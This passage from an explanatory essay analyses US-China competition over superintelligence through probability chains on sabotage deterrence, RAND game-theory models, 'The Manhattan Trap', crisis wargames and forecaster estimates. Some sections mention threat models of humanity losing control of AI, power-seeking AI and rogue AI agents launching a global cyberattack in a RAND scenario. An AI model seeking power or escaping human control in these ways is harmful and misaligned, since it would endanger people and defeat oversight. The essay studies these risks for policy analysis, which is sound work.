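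Lowering each estimate in turn to 40 per cent has these effects:

| Estimate lowered to 40% | China causes the delay and the US backs down | China causes the delay and the US does not back down | China causes no such delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| China expects to lose its power | 14% | 10% | 76% |
| China acts | 17% | 11% | 72% |
| The US backs down | 17% | 25% | 58% |

Someone more sceptical than Delaney about any one claim would put the chance that MAIM works at 14 to 17 per cent. The danger of a confrontation varies much more, falling if they doubt that China would act and rising if they doubt that the United States would give way.

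The claims also affect each other. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If American stubbornness lowered to 40 per cent both the chance that China acts and the chance that the United States backs down, MAIM would work only 11 per cent of the time. The chance of an attack that the United States resisted would still be 17 per cent, as in the original chain.

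Each estimate also averages over very different situations. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. If such a war were 20 per cent likely and made Chinese action 90 per cent likely, his overall figure of 60 per cent would imply about 53 per cent in peacetime. A government using his numbers would need to know whether it was facing wartime or peacetime risk.

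He also thinks that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. This estimate is separate from the 70 per cent, which concerns what China would believe. China might fear domination that would never happen, or fail to foresee it when the threat was real. Neither estimate covers the chance that the United States would abuse its position. Because nobody has a record of forecasting events like these, the chain is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for predicting what will happen.

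### Two countries choosing how fast to go

A formal model can show which assumptions make a race attractive, even if nobody knows how likely the race is to end badly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a cautious pace and a faster one that gives up some safety work. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do.

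Exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI. It gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff of B as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

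Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.25. By accelerating against a cautious rival, a country raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so this adds 0.25 × 80 = 20 to its expected payoff. In general, the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), which the country has to weigh against *c*.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
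| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by both being cautious. When *c* is 30, this is a *coordination game*, in which a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 by accelerating too and only 10 by holding back.

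Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second still gains something, but a government that expected to be dominated would not. If coming second were worth −100, the gap between winning and losing would grow from 80 to 200, and accelerating alone would add 50. A shared danger of 30 would no longer be enough to deter either side from accelerating. So the more decisive a lead looks, the more dangerous the technology has to seem before the two sides can cooperate.

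The mutual race is always stable in this model because the model assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no danger. Once its rival has accelerated, a country suffers the full harm anyway and might as well compete. If two accelerating countries instead raised the harm from 30 to 60, joining the race would be worth 0 and holding back would still be worth 10, so both countries would prefer caution whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. The assumption seems quite likely to be wrong, since a second hurried project adds another chance of disaster.

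In a longer version of the model, the countries keep earning ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose each has to choose one pace and keep to it. Accelerating alone, with *c* at 10, brings a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, mutual caution is stable only if a cautious country earns at least 1.1 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. With a 50 per cent chance, it has to earn at least 10 more. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. It may be hard even when AGI seems far away, because a developer with better models can usually sell more of them.

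If the countries can change pace from round to round, each can threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other accelerates. This threat can keep both cautious while AGI looks distant, if they do better under mutual caution than in a mutual race. But it works only if each country can see when its rival accelerates, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

Root's games between the United States and China include sabotage and military attack, which the earlier model leaves out or counts as part of *c*. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, as well as repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each of these makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root finally adds risks, such as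 misuse and misaligned AI, that accumulate as the technology advances.

Repeated play can help cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it worsens the outcome in Root's, which is a good reason not to rely much on either result alone. In both models, a large enough shared danger could change the game. Neither model can show whether the danger is that large, because nobody has measured the payoffs.

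### Whether a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to reach a conclusion without measuring the risks. They take two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race to develop superintelligence, and ask what else would follow from them. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

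If both are true, an American project threatens China's survival and gives China a reason to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size uses too much energy and equipment, and employs too many people, to stay secret. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but it would expect to win only if the race were very close, and then neither side could spare time for safety.

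Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. If China cannot steal the research, it has more reason to use force.

The same assumptions make it harder to keep control of the technology. A system would have to be able to overpower every foreign army and every other advanced AI to give its owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would require extremely fast progress, since rivals would see a gradual lead coming and interfere or catch up. But fast progress leaves engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. Losing control of it would also be disastrous for the country that built it, because by assumption no army could stop it.

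Even if the system's owners kept control of it, they could use it to stage a coup at home. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might then lose its own democracy after winning a race it had entered to protect democracy.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. It is less serious for someone who wants a useful lead in AI but doubts that any lead could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States could seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also treat the case of an unaware China too hastily. The United States might race precisely because China did not yet understand the stakes but probably would in a few years.

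Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a *trust dilemma*, another name for the kind of coordination game described above. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country needs very little trust to hold back, and should do so as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

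Another of their examples shows how a race could start even when everyone knows it is dangerous. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose also that it regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, since 10 per cent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

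Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on verification at least as much as on the dangers of racing. They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe think civilian and military AI are too closely connected to inspect easily. Their view is more convincing because, so far, the companies with the most advanced models also sell AI to the public.

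### Games with human players

All these arguments treat governments as consistent calculators. Crisis games replace them with people who have to make a decision in a few hours.

In RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. They must recommend a response to a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants often have relevant experience. The ten exercises in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts and concerned a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

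*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario closest to a race for a decisive lead. Participants first heard that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

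Participants often wanted more investment in AI and looser energy regulations, and some considered giving AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about the larger aim. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up America's, while those more worried about the technology itself were prepared to give up an absolute lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had the same intelligence reports, so better information about China would not necessarily have resolved their disagreement.

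Participants also had no quick way to find out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Some believed it would, and this made them more willing to risk destabilising relations with China. A president might have to make the same judgement after hearing from a company that stood to gain from the answer.

Other games in the series suggest that identifying an attacker could be hard. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about AI taking jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond. Players also needed to identify the attacker in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, in which rogue AI agents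 launched a global cyberattack. If a government mistook an attack like that for the work of a foreign rival, a loss of control over AI could start a war.

Every participant in these exercises plays on the American side and the designers decide what China does, so the results can't show whether China would start a crash programme or attack a data centre.

A board game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) usually has four teams, representing AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the game's developers have become more concerned about this. Disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress in the game without stopping it, and make relations less stable. Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks in the game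 as evidence that a race could lead to war.

RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study this danger. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game examines when either country might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress, how beliefs about how fast AI is advancing affect the risks players will take, and what eases or worsens the competition. RAND presents its first results only as observations and hypotheses from early plays.

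That caution is sensible, because if three of six games ended in an attack, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent, even if the players were a random sample of future leaders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that researchers can rarely control for the players' backgrounds, and that games give people a strong bias toward action. Waiting makes for a dull game, even though it might avoid a war in reality, so the games may well exaggerate how often governments would attack. CNAS, a Washington think tank, treats such exercises as indicative rather than predictive, and wants other kinds of analysis to test their results. The games are more useful for learning what officials would want to know, and which beliefs they would disagree about, than for estimating the chance of war.

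### Whether the dangers can be ranked

Rendall and colleagues think that most discussion of an AI race leaves out its worst danger. People who study international relations are familiar with the risks that a country will lose an arms race or that the race will cause a war. Rendall and colleagues add the risk that humanity could lose control of AI altogether, which they write "could be far worse".

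Rendall and colleagues base their case more on how bad losing control of AI would be than on how likely it is. If it would be ten times as bad as a war, it is the greater risk whenever it is more than a tenth as likely. They do not claim that it is certain, or even likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but an AI could seek power and fail to get it. Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can say clearly what it would be. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

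Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Rendall and colleagues think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war over it but also less likely to prepare for a loss of control. They also see little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

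Forecasters have tried to quantify and compare some of the dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The table gives their median estimates for the period up to 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
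| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The ranking of the two dangers therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The estimates also come from a tournament held before most of the progress that made a decisive AI lead seem plausible.

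The table does not include domination. A small group could take over the world and rule it permanently without killing a tenth of its people, and forecasts that count deaths would miss this. Caplan's guess about a lasting totalitarian world government is one of the few attempts to quantify a similar risk.

80,000 Hours treats extreme power concentration as a separate problem from AI systems that seek power for themselves. It ranks problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are, to help people decide what to work on. A problem could therefore rank highly because almost nobody is working on it, even if another is more likely to end in disaster.

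People also disagree about which outcome is worst. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the government regards foreign domination and extinction as equally bad. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials who think in terms of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

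Delaney compares three possible futures and shows how these values affect the choice between them. In one, the conflict over AI escalates to nuclear war. In another, the threat of sabotage leads the United States and China to agree on a long joint slowdown. In the third, China does not interfere and the United States races ahead alone. The slowdown leaves more time than racing does for *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, but it leads to a future shared with China rather than one dominated by the United States.

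Suppose alignment succeeds 80 per cent of the time after a slowdown and 50 per cent of the time after a race. Suppose also that failed alignment and nuclear war are both worth 0. Three people who accept all of this could still disagree about whether to encourage the threat of sabotage:

| Value of a shared future | Value of an American-dominated future | Worth of a slowdown | Worth of a race | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
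|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 60 | 100 | 48 | 50 | None |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 75% |

The person in the middle row prefers a race even if the threat of sabotage carries no risk of war. The person in the last row would accept a very high risk of war to avoid American domination. The limits also depend on factual assumptions. If a slowdown raised the chance of successful alignment only to 60 per cent, the first person's limit would fall from 38 to 17 per cent. If instead humanity could recover from a nuclear war, so that this outcome was worth 30 rather than 0, the limit would rise from 38 to 60 per cent.

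War, domination and loss of control therefore cannot be fully ranked without deciding how bad each would be. But people with different values can still agree on some policies. Delaney thinks research on verification and alignment would be worthwhile whether one prefers a slowdown or a race, because it would make an agreement possible if governments wanted one and shorten any pause they needed. He also wants American officials to take the dangers of AI more seriously, but the effect may depend on which danger they hear about. In the Two Moonshots games, concern about safety led participants towards an agreement with China, while fear of falling behind led them towards a race.
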